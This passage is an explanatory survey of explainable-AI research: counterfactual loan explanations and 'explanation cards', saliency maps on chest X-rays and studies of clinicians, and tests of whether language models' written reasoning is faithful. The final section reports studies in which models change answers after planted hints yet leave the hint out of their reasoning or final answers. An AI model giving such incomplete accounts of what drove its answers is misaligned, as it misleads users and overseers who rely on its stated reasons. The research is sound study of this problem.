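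This test is easy to pass, since ruling out a single list is enough, but a faithful explanation can still fail it. "We refused you because your score was too low" is true but adds no information beyond the decision. The table gives the main results, assuming that inputs vary continuously and that customers can be anywhere in the range. An "anchor" is a rule such as "people under 35 with less than $5,000 are refused", together with the share of those people for whom it holds.

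| Explanation | Fully uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the applicant's position | All differentiable functions, even with a limited slope; all polynomials | Functions with limited slope and curvature; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth; additive models with a tree of any depth for each input | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
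| Anchor without exceptions | – | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Trees of any depth; all continuous or differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with limited slope, if the letter also gives the score at the suggested point |
| Counterfactual that is certain to be the nearest | – | Trees of any depth; all continuous or differentiable functions |

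The impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues did not cover decision trees or counterfactuals, so this result extends the problem to many of the models and letters banks might use.

The result is most surprising for additive models, because SHAP works as well as it possibly could on them. Each input's share is exactly the height of its curve at the applicant's position, measured from the curve's average. But if the curve can jump anywhere, we can't infer its height for the next customer from its height for this applicant.

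### Why a deep tree can fit any advice

The proof for counterfactuals starts with any group of customers and any list of decisions about them that was possible before the letter arrived. A tree of unlimited depth can keep splitting the group until each customer has a separate end point, or leaf. It can therefore produce the whole list, refuse our applicant, and use one extra leaf to approve the person described in the letter. So the letter rules out none of the lists that were possible before.

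A shallow tree has few leaves, which limits the patterns of decisions it can produce. Suppose the bank's tree uses only the balance and reaches each decision after at most two questions, so it has at most four leaves. Before the letter, the applicant couldn't rule out that the bank would approve customers with $1,000 and $3,000 but refuse those with $2,000 and $4,000, because that pattern needs only four leaves. If the letter then says that someone with $14,000 would be approved, the pattern needs a fifth leaf, so the applicant can rule it out.

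Limiting the tree's depth helps little if the limit is high. A tree up to 20 questions deep can have more than a million leaves, so by the same reasoning a letter still doesn't rule out anything about any group of fewer than about a million customers. No applicant could use the information in such a letter, even though the letter would count as informative.

A counterfactual that is certain to be the nearest is different because it describes a whole region. If no smaller change to any combination of inputs would have worked, the bank also refuses everyone closer to the applicant than the person described in the letter. Most programs use shortcuts in their search, so they can't guarantee that they have found the nearest counterfactual. The bank also can't just prove that $14,000 is the smallest change to any single input that would have worked, because almost every other customer differs from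 the applicant in several inputs.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers only data in tables, and Günther and colleagues leave text and language models to later work. It also doesn't show that the explanations are false. The bank would have approved a 32-year-old with $50,000 and $14,000, and an applicant who can match that profile exactly will get the loan, provided the model stays the same. Exact matches do happen, because banks often record ages in whole years and may round balances, but the theorem assumes continuous inputs and so treats them as impossible. The explanation doesn't help her predict the decision for anyone else, including herself at 34.

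Another limit is that the theorem only covers what an applicant can know for certain. An applicant who thinks that models like the three-tree forest are rare can reasonably expect $16,000 to be at least as good as $14,000. She will often be right, but her confidence comes from her beliefs about banks, not from the letter. Günther and colleagues also prove that collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't help someone rule things out for certain, although overlapping anchors might. A consumer group with 100,000 letters could still probably make good guesses about a bank's model, and Günther and colleagues name this kind of reasoning as a subject for future research.

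They still see a use for explanations, since developers can look for bugs with them. But a misleading explanation might lead an applicant to spend two years saving.

### Adding the small print

One remedy the theorem suggests is to tell people what they can and can't conclude from an explanation. In their paper on the 32-year-old applicant, Günther and colleagues propose that companies do this in plain language on an "explanation card" attached to each explanation.

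Their main example uses a decision tree trained on old German credit data, with amounts in Deutschmarks (DM). The bank has refused an applicant who has no savings, and advises her to open a savings account and put 100 DM in it. The card adds that:

- the advice holds as long as she has more than 100 DM in savings and does not open a checking account
- her housing and any other loans make no difference
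- changes in other inputs, such as her job or the number of people who depend on her, might lead to another refusal
- the bank refuses similar applicants for the same reason and gives them the same advice, if they are under 26.5, have no checking account and have less than 100 DM in savings

The warning about the checking account is useful because someone who goes to a bank to open one account might easily open the other. However, the applicant's age is the one thing she can't keep from changing, and the card doesn't show whether the advice will still hold after her next birthday.

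A second card is for someone a model predicts to have a low income. It recommends getting a master's degree and working 32 hours a week instead of 25, but guarantees the result only if the person doesn't go on to a higher degree such as a doctorate, which few people would guess might count against them.

To write a card, the company has to find a region around the suggested point where the decision stays the same. This is easy for a single tree, because each question on the way to a leaf limits one input, and together these limits form a box in which everyone gets the same decision. Suppose the 32-year-old's bank uses a tree in which the suggested point falls into a box of approved people aged 25 to 40 with at least $12,000. The bank can tell her on the card that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that saving more won't hurt. She would also learn that she needs only $12,000, so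 the $14,000 in her letter was not the smallest change.

To find out who should get the same advice, the company lowers the balances in the approved box by the recommended $10,000, so the box covers people aged 25 to 40 with at least $2,000. If the applicant is in a box of refused people aged 30 to 50 with less than $6,000, the two boxes overlap for people aged 30 to 40 with at least $2,000 but less than $6,000. Everyone in the overlap is refused now but would get the loan with another $10,000.

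Günther and colleagues prove that either kind of box makes a counterfactual informative, even if the model could be any continuous function. Without a box, the counterfactual is uninformative, even with a guarantee that increasing one input never hurts the applicant. She therefore doesn't need to know that the model is simple, as long as the bank has checked that it behaves simply for inputs close to hers.

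A box can also be too small to be useful, but the applicant can see that from the card. For the invented forest of three trees, she would learn from an accurate card that, unless her income rises to at least $80,000, the advice works only if she reapplies before she turns 33 with a balance between $14,000 and $15,000. She would at least know not to spend two years saving to follow the advice.

Cards are harder to write for larger models. Günther and colleagues calculated boxes only for single trees and used forests just to illustrate the problem. For a forest, a company could use the region where all the trees' boxes overlap, but with hundreds of trees this overlap may be tiny even if the true region is large. A company could also test random nearby points to see whether the decision changes, which would give it evidence but not a guarantee.

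Cards don't solve the problem of knock-on effects, but they divide the work sensibly, because the bank knows which inputs must stay the same and the applicant knows better than the bank whether her plans would change them. But each card reveals exact thresholds from the model, and anyone who collected enough of them could reconstruct much of a small tree. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* describes this tension between making explanations useful and keeping the model hidden.

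Günther and colleagues also designed a card for doctors who use SHAP. In their example, a model for heart disease gives a 43-year-old patient's age a share of −0.22, while 53-year-olds have shares of about zero. A doctor who concludes that the same patient would have a higher predicted risk at 53 could be wrong. For one patient, the predicted risk fell when the researchers raised only the patient's age, even though the shares for age rose with age among similar patients. The shares of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, may have changed with age too.

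The card therefore takes the 50 most similar patients, varies each patient's age in the model, and plots the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If the lines are far apart, the doctor shouldn't read the SHAP shares as the effect of age. The most useful part of this card comes from rerunning the model, which the company could do without SHAP.

They suggest that cards could help companies comply with the AI Act, including Article 86. But they have not yet tested the cards on people, and they leave for future studies the questions of what readers assume about explanations and whether cards correct those assumptions. It is therefore still unknown whether a refused applicant who reads the German card would remember not to open a checking account. They cite a 2024 study by VanNostrand and colleagues as evidence that lay people find counterfactuals that give a range easier to understand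 than those that give a single point. But more information can also do harm. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the model's formula were worse at correcting its mistakes.

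## Heat maps on medical images and their effect on doctors

A bank can at least name savings and age in a letter, because they mean something by themselves. A chest X-ray typically reaches a neural network as tens of thousands of brightness values or more, and a doctor could not use a list of each value's share in the prediction. Developers usually colour the pixels by importance instead and lay the colours over the X-ray to make a heat map, or saliency map. A doctor who sees a prediction of pneumonia and a bright patch over one lung will probably conclude that the model has found something there.

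### How the colours get onto the X-ray

The simplest heat map shows the gradient:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the image and S is the network's score for a diagnosis. For each pixel, the gradient is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel alone became very slightly brighter.

Grad-CAM, the most common alternative, uses patterns instead of pixels. The later layers of an image network record how strongly various learned patterns appear in each part of the picture. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network whose last such layer has 1,024 patterns on a grid of 10 by 10 cells. The X-rays were 320 pixels wide, so each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The heat in the cell at position (u, v) is

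L(u, v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(u, v))

where Aₖ(u, v) is the strength of pattern k in that cell, and αₖ is the average gradient of the score with respect to that pattern over the whole grid. The software then stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray, which is why Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs.

Suppose a network detects three patterns: cloudy patches (α = 2), rib edges (α = −1) and the metal letter that radiographers place beside a patient to mark left or right (α = 5). A cell with a cloudiness of 3, an edge strength of 1 and no letter gets 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. A cell that contains only the letter, at a strength of 1, also gets 5. Both cells have the same colour on the map, although one contains a possible sign of pneumonia and the other a piece of metal. Grad-CAM adds together the network's separate numbers for each pattern, so the map shows where the network is sensitive but not what it detected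 there.

A gradient map has the same weakness, and pixels are also poor units for explaining cause. The savings input in a loan model means the same thing for every customer, but the same pixel in an X-ray may show a rib in one patient and lung in the next. A pixel's effect also depends on its neighbours, since one bright pixel means nothing but a thousand together may be a tumour. The gradient also measures only the effect of tiny changes in brightness. A doctor would rather know whether the network would still predict pneumonia if the shadow on the lung were gone, which requires replacing the shadow with realistic healthy lung and running the network again.

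### Maps that survived scrambling

A heat map can look convincing even when it has little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing networks' learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and redrawing the maps. A network with random weights recognizes nothing, so a map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal.

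Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. But maps made with Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient that drops negative values as it passes back through the network, stayed almost the same. So did maps that combined Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM. With integrated gradients, people could still make out the shape of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, though the signs of the values had changed.

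In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorized the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. They compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any model. The maps look like explanations because the outlines follow the object in the picture.

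Later work made it less clear which methods pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the images and the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backprop highlighted the right one and passed. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight methods on chest X-rays. Guided Backprop passed there too, but XRAI, the best at finding disease, failed because its maps did not change enough when the network's weights were randomized. So a hospital can't choose a method from a general list of those that passed. Passing also shows only that the map depends on the network in some way.

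### Comparing heat maps with radiologists

Radiologists can outline disease on an X-ray, so researchers can check whether a heat map highlights the same area. Arun and colleagues compared eight heat map methods with one fixed picture, made by averaging radiologists' outlines from earlier patients and used for every patient. For collapsed lungs, only XRAI did significantly better than the fixed picture. On a scale where 1 is perfect, XRAI scored 0.224 and the fixed picture 0.142. A network trained specifically to outline collapsed lungs scored 0.404.

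Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared heat maps with radiologists' markings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for 10 conditions, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same X-rays. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven heat map methods tested. On average, its hottest point fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often than the point the second group chose. It did worst on lung lesions, and the gap was generally larger when the abnormality was small or had a complicated shape. But its outlines of two conditions, including consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material), matched the reference better than the second group's did.

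The network detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point of its map landed on the device only 35.7% of the time. Either the network recognized devices by something else in the image, or Grad-CAM failed to show what it used. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which, and this limits all comparisons with radiologists. If a network relies on a metal letter, a faithful map should highlight the letter rather than the disease. Conversely, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) points out that a map may overlap a lesion just because of the image's structure, even if the network used other evidence.

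In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues still found a gap between heat maps and radiologists. They tested two networks on 520 findings from the same Stanford collection. Grad-CAM's hottest point hit the target for 57.5% of findings with a conventional image network and 38.1% with a transformer, a newer design, while radiologists hit it for 88.8%.

### A plausible map with a wrong answer

Recent studies test whether heat maps can warn a doctor that a prediction is wrong, whereas earlier ones tested whether the maps look right. Chapagai and colleagues trained their networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made more than 300,000 decisions about whether a finding was present. Between 47% and 66% of the findings a network reported were false, depending on the network and the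 place, so the study had many errors on which to test the maps as warnings.

They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and compared this with the network's confidence, defined as how far its score was from the cut-off. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM and the conventional network. Each number is an AUC for telling correct findings from false ones, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

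| Where | Map's concentration on the chest | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The map did not help identify false findings at the first two sites, and at the third it was less useful than the model's confidence alone. Combining the map with confidence didn't help either. At the NIH, among findings with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be false. In Hanoi they were less likely to be false, so an error detector tuned at the NIH performed worse there when it used the map as well as confidence.

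For networks like this one, a map adds little because it is the same score spread over a picture. If negative values are left in, the heat in all the cells adds up to the score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. When a network reports pneumonia with high confidence, it has detected strong apparent evidence in the chest, whether or not the report is correct.

Chapagai and colleagues tested only one property of the maps and did not ask radiologists to use them. A radiologist might notice something that a measure of concentration misses, but a map that highlights the lungs would reassure most people.

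Heat maps may be even less reliable for newer models that answer questions about a scan in words. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested maps of "attention", the internal numbers that control how much the model draws on each part of the image. They divided X-rays into a grid of patches, usually 256, covered one patch at a time with grey, and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer changed. Covering a patch is an intervention, but a crude one, because real X-rays don't contain grey squares.

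On the main dataset, the parts of the image with more attention tended to be slightly less important to the answer for two models. The correlation was −0.098 for MedGemma, a medical model, and −0.117 for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL. It was positive for a third model, LLaVA-RAD, but that model gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time. On another dataset, MedGemma's correlations were slightly above zero. Two conventional chest X-ray networks passed the tests of whether maps point to disease, so the tests can detect a useful map. All the language models were small, with at most 8 billion weights, and larger ones may do better.

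### Showing 457 clinicians a biased model

None of these experiments shows how doctors use heat maps. Regulators have hoped doctors would use explanations to catch a model's mistakes. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

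In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this hope in a randomized study. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part in an online survey. For each patient with acute respiratory failure, they reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

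Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI, then six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over, and another exaggerated the risk of heart failure in patients with obesity. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* reports that the heat map appeared only when the model scored a diagnosis at least 50 out of 100.

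| | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models harmed clinicians' decisions far more than the standard model helped them. Live Science reports that clinicians also chose the right treatment less often, dropping from 70.3% of the time without AI to 55.1% with a biased model, whether or not they saw an explanation.

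Heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 percentage points of accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased models. The 95% confidence interval for this effect runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps could have helped modestly, done nothing, or done slight harm. The study makes it very unlikely that the maps would have restored most of the lost accuracy here, but it doesn't prove that maps never help people catch a bias.

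This result is difficult for defenders of heat maps because these maps were not misleading in the way the Hanoi maps might be. The model that linked old age to pneumonia had learned to estimate age, which shows in bone density. Its map highlighted the collarbones and spine but not the lungs. It showed only the location, so to catch the bias a clinician had to notice the highlighted bones, work out that they reveal age, and conclude that the pneumonia score was worthless, while also diagnosing the patient.

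Training might improve this. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants had not known that AI could be systematically biased according to patients' demographics. The study also included no radiologists, who look at far more X-rays and might be more likely to notice that a heat map highlighting the spine is odd. But the researchers deliberately made the biases obvious, and real ones may be harder to spot.

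### Later studies of doctors

Other trials suggest that most of the benefit comes from the AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was too small to distinguish from chance.

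*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a more favourable result. Three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw Grad-CAM maps, and they read scans about 25% faster. But they always looked at each scan without the map first, so seeing the scan a second time could account for some or all of the improvement.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies, across different kinds of medical AI, that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In some studies, clinicians trusted the AI less after it explained incorrect advice, which is the effect an explanation should have when the advice is wrong.

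The type of explanation and the doctor's experience may account for some of these differences. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to particular features of the image than with comparisons to typical cases. It also cites a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most and experts did not benefit significantly.

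Written explanations could supply what a heat map leaves out, since a sentence can name the shadow or the metal letter. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 33 physicians rated several kinds of explanation. They preferred a written report together with a box drawn around the abnormality, which they found the most understandable and complete. However, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across the kinds of explanation tested, so their preference is weak evidence that reports would protect patients. Martens and colleagues warn that a doctor may follow bad advice because the explanation fits what she already believes, and a fluent report can easily fit those beliefs. Chapagai and colleagues propose testing written explanations as they tested heat maps, by checking at several hospitals whether the explanations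 detect errors better than the model's confidence does.

Counterfactual images, which are altered until the model's prediction changes, also show what a model responds to. The systematic review describes an experiment in which 118 people without medical expertise saw either counterfactual images or one of two kinds of importance map. Those who saw the counterfactuals reported better understanding and more trust and satisfaction. These results don't show that counterfactuals would help a doctor catch a biased model, and greater trust might make that harder.

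### Testing the model before explaining the case

In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that hospitals should stop expecting explanations to show whether a prediction is right for a particular patient. They wanted hospitals to rely on thorough validation, which means testing a model on many patients, including patients from places where it was not developed. Doctors already judge some drugs this way. They prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works, because they had good evidence that it was effective.

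The results since then mostly support them. Chapagai and colleagues found a serious failure, which no heat map would have revealed, just by testing their conventional network at a new hospital. With the cut-off chosen at the NIH, the network detected 42.4% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked Stanford patients well, so a new cut-off could have fixed much of the problem. Chapagai and colleagues recommend using a hospital's labelled cases to reset the cut-offs and confidence scores before using any for checks based on heat maps.

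Validation doesn't show whether a prediction is right for one patient either, but the model's confidence helps a little. When Chapagai and colleagues kept only the more confident half of the findings in Hanoi, the share of false findings fell from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half whose heat maps concentrated most on the chest lowered the share only to 50.3%.

The best defense of heat maps is that they have helped developers discover what their models rely on. *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images* describes a network whose Grad-CAM maps were brightest outside the lungs, which suggested a bias in the public X-ray collections. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes how DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps and artificially altered images to examine models that detected COVID-19 on X-rays. They found that the models relied partly on shortcuts such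 as the letters marking the patient's left or right side. Different hospitals use different letters, and the COVID images came from different hospitals than the other images.

Ghassemi and colleagues can accept this, since they object to using explanations for single patients. Developers can use heat maps to find possible problems to check, as they do with SHAP. They can look at hundreds of maps, notice that the maps repeatedly highlight the corner of the image, cover the letter there, and run the model again. *Developing and Validating Multi-Modal Models for Mortality Prediction in COVID-19 Patients* criticizes researchers for often skipping such checks and publishing a few maps as if they were enough.

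Heat maps also work best for shortcuts confined to one part of the image. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* describes a pneumonia model, studied by Zech and colleagues, that had learned to recognize images from the X-ray machine in an emergency room, where pneumonia was more common. If a machine gives the whole image a slightly different contrast, the heat map may show no bright spot for a doctor to notice. Testing the model at a hospital without that machine would expose the problem more reliably.

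But validation can miss a shortcut that works at every test site. The rule that asthma protects pneumonia patients would have passed a test at any hospital that sent its asthma patients to intensive care. An image model that learned a similar pattern would pass too. Developers therefore still need to find out what the model responds to before a hospital changes its care based on the model's output.

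## A language model's own account of its reasoning

Anyone can type "why?" and get a chatbot's explanation of its answer in ordinary English, whereas a doctor has to interpret a heat map. The user needs no access to the weights, no baseline and no special software, and the reply reads much like the reasons a colleague might give.

When a user asks a language model to explain an answer, the explanation is another output of the model, not a record of how it produced the answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. If a user asks why it recommended refusing a loan, the model takes the whole conversation as input and writes a reply that its training has made likely. It has learned from many explanations written by people, so it can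 write a sensible reason for refusing a loan whether or not that reason affected the recommendation.

The reason a language model gives for its answer may be the true one, because the model can reuse some of its earlier internal results when it writes the explanation. But the process of writing the explanation includes no check against those results. When asked how it had added two numbers, one model described the method taught in school, although it had used a different one.

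### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Unlike an explanation written after a decision, a chain of thought might influence the model's answer, because the model writes it first and it becomes part of the input for the answer. Reasoning models write especially long chains of thought. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make highly scored outputs more likely, and they often score only the final answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) remark in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that the resulting text is so readable that people are tempted to take it for the process that produced the answer.

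Whether a language model's written reasoning is a faithful account of how it reached its answer depends on how the prompt affects the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) distinguishes two paths. The prompt can affect the written reasoning, which then affects the answer, or it can affect the answer directly, because the model still has the prompt as input when it writes the answer.

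Suppose a bank gives a language model an applicant's file, which includes her postcode. The model writes a paragraph about her income and her missed payment, then recommends refusal. If the postcode changed the recommendation directly, the paragraph is incomplete. But the postcode could also have changed the recommendation by affecting what the model wrote, leading it to emphasize the missed payment and leave out her savings. In either case, a reader would not learn that the postcode had an effect.

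Jia and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Let P be the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer:

- **Sufficiency:** H(A | C) is low, meaning that someone who has read the reasoning has little uncertainty left about the answer.
- **Completeness:** I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, meaning that once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer.
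- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer.

The first two could hold for reasoning that the model never used, so the third requires an intervention. Together, the three rule out the direct path, but the postcode could still bias the paragraph. The applicant would then still not know why she was refused, even though the paragraph determined the recommendation, the file added nothing further, and a different paragraph would have led to a different recommendation.

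The conditions are also hard to measure. One way to test necessity is to block the model from using its reasoning when it answers and measure how much the probabilities of the possible answers change. Jia and colleagues tried this on two models. In cases where a misleading hint had changed the model's answer, one model mentioned the hint 89.4% of the time and the other only 54.3%, yet the test ranked the second model's answers as more dependent on the reasoning. A gradient-based measure, like those behind heat maps, ranked the two models in the expected order, but two models are a small sample.

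### Planting a hint

Nobody can tell from a single conversation which details of a prompt mattered, so researchers plant a detail of their own. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favours option B.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to B.
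4. Check whether the written reasoning gives the hint as a reason.

Only the hint differs between the two runs, so it almost certainly caused the change in answer. Young used a setting that makes the models pick the most probable token each time, which keeps chance differences small. If the model's stated reasoning supports B only with the biology of the cell, it leaves out a cause of the answer. Passing the test is less conclusive than failing it, because a model that mentions the professor may still leave out another cause that nobody planted.

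Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They suggested answers to language models, or gave them worked examples in which the right option was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion or that position, but their written reasoning didn't mention either.

Those models came before today's reasoning models, whose written reasoning might have been a fuller account of what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning included the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it. When reinforcement learning made a model rely on hints more, its reasoning included them less than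 2% of the time.

In March 2026, Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions from university-level and graduate-level tests. A written hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In 69.7% of them, the hint appeared in the model's reasoning as a reason for its answer, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size was a weak predictor of its rate. For example, two models with 32 billion weights each had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

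The kind of hint mattered as well:

| Hint | How often the reasoning gave it as a reason |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's data tags | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

Young observes that models' explanations were most likely to mention hints that involve breaking rules and least likely to mention social pressure. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer looking for cheating, but less so for a doctor who mentions her own suspicion when she asks for a second opinion, because her remark applies social pressure much as the professor's does.

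### What counts as mentioning a hint

Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost double the earlier 39%. Young gives three likely reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the company may have updated the model, and the new scoring counted more answers as open. All three could have contributed, so figures for different models can be compared only within a single study.

The scoring method alone can greatly change the result. The rates above come from another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young also ran a second method that first searched for telltale phrases and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of judges. For the professor hint, this method counted 97.3% of the cases as open, against 53.9% for Claude. A model may write that the professor favours B, say it will work out the answer independently, and then choose B.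 The phrase search counts this as a mention, but a reader would conclude that the professor made no difference, even though the model had chosen another option without the hint.

All of Young's hints were also wrong, and models may be less likely to mention helpful ones. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If that holds more widely, tests with wrong hints overstate how often models mention the cues they use in everyday prompts, where most cues are probably helpful. Other researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning in ordinary conversations.

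### Reasoning that mentions the hint and an answer that doesn't

Many people see only the final answer. In the companion study *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched for hint-related words separately in the reasoning and the final answer, using 10,506 cases from the same experiment. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%.

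The table sets these results beside the rates from the first study for six of the models.

| Model | Reasoning gives the hint as a reason | Hint words in the reasoning but not in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 19.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 43.7% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 32.6% |

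The two models with the most faithful reasoning almost never included the information about the hints in their final answers to the user. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, used no hint-related words in its final answers across 819 cases.

The gap is probably real, but part of it has simpler explanations. The instructions told the models to select exactly one answer, and a single-letter reply leaves no room to mention anything else. The reasoning is also much longer than the answer, often thousands of tokens, and the word lists for some hints included common words such as "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", which could appear by chance. "Professor" is less likely to appear by chance, and for that hint a lower share of cases, 38.7%, had listed words only in the reasoning.

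Young suggests that the gap is a side effect of training rather than deliberate deception. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, telling the user where the answer came from earns no reward. The cause of the omission makes little difference to a refused loan applicant. The CJEU requires an account of the procedure the company actually applied, and a letter based on the model's final answer could leave out something the bank could have read in the reasoning.

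### Two self-checks that look the same

Reasoning can mention every influence and still mislead a reader about which steps mattered. In September 2026 Du and colleagues measured this by resampling. They stopped a model after a given step of its reasoning, let it finish 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached the same final answer as before. Then they did the same from just after the next step. The importance of step a, given everything written before it, s, is

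A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the chance of reaching that final answer without yet having written the step, and Q(s, a) is the chance with the step in place.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and checked its work, but the chance of its final answer didn't change. About 85 steps later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%. Both sentences look like careful checking, but only the second affected the chance of the final answer.

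Du and colleagues counted a reasoning step as consequential if it very probably changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. About 2% of steps met this threshold when a small model answered maths questions without its long reasoning mode. A reader who picks out the convincing steps will therefore usually pick inconsequential ones, unless the text contains some clue to which steps mattered.

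Du and colleagues tested whether other language models could judge each step's importance from the text. The best model did better than chance but scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. They then trained models, called critics, for this task. When the final answer was wrong, 55% to 60% of the steps that the critics ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, which is about as good as possible. When the answer was right, only 8% to 16% were, although about 72% was achievable. The critics may have done well on wrong answers partly because the models they judged often produced a wrong answer suddenly in the last step, which is an easy clue.

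The judges were open models with at most 32 billion weights, so a leading model might do better. But the trained critics barely improved with size, which suggests that the information may not be in the text.

A step can be necessary and still score zero under resampling. If a model adds a column of figures and always gets each line right, every line may be needed, but no line raises the chance of the final answer, because that chance was already close to 100%. Resampling only identifies the steps at which the outcome was still uncertain.

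The method also helps explain the hint experiment. Du and colleagues gave a small reasoning model 100 real-life disputes and asked whether the writer of each was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. With a hint that the writer was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses contained such a step. In most cases, then, the answer was practically fixed before the reasoning began, and even a sentence that openly mentioned the hint did not affect it.

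### When the model needs its reasoning

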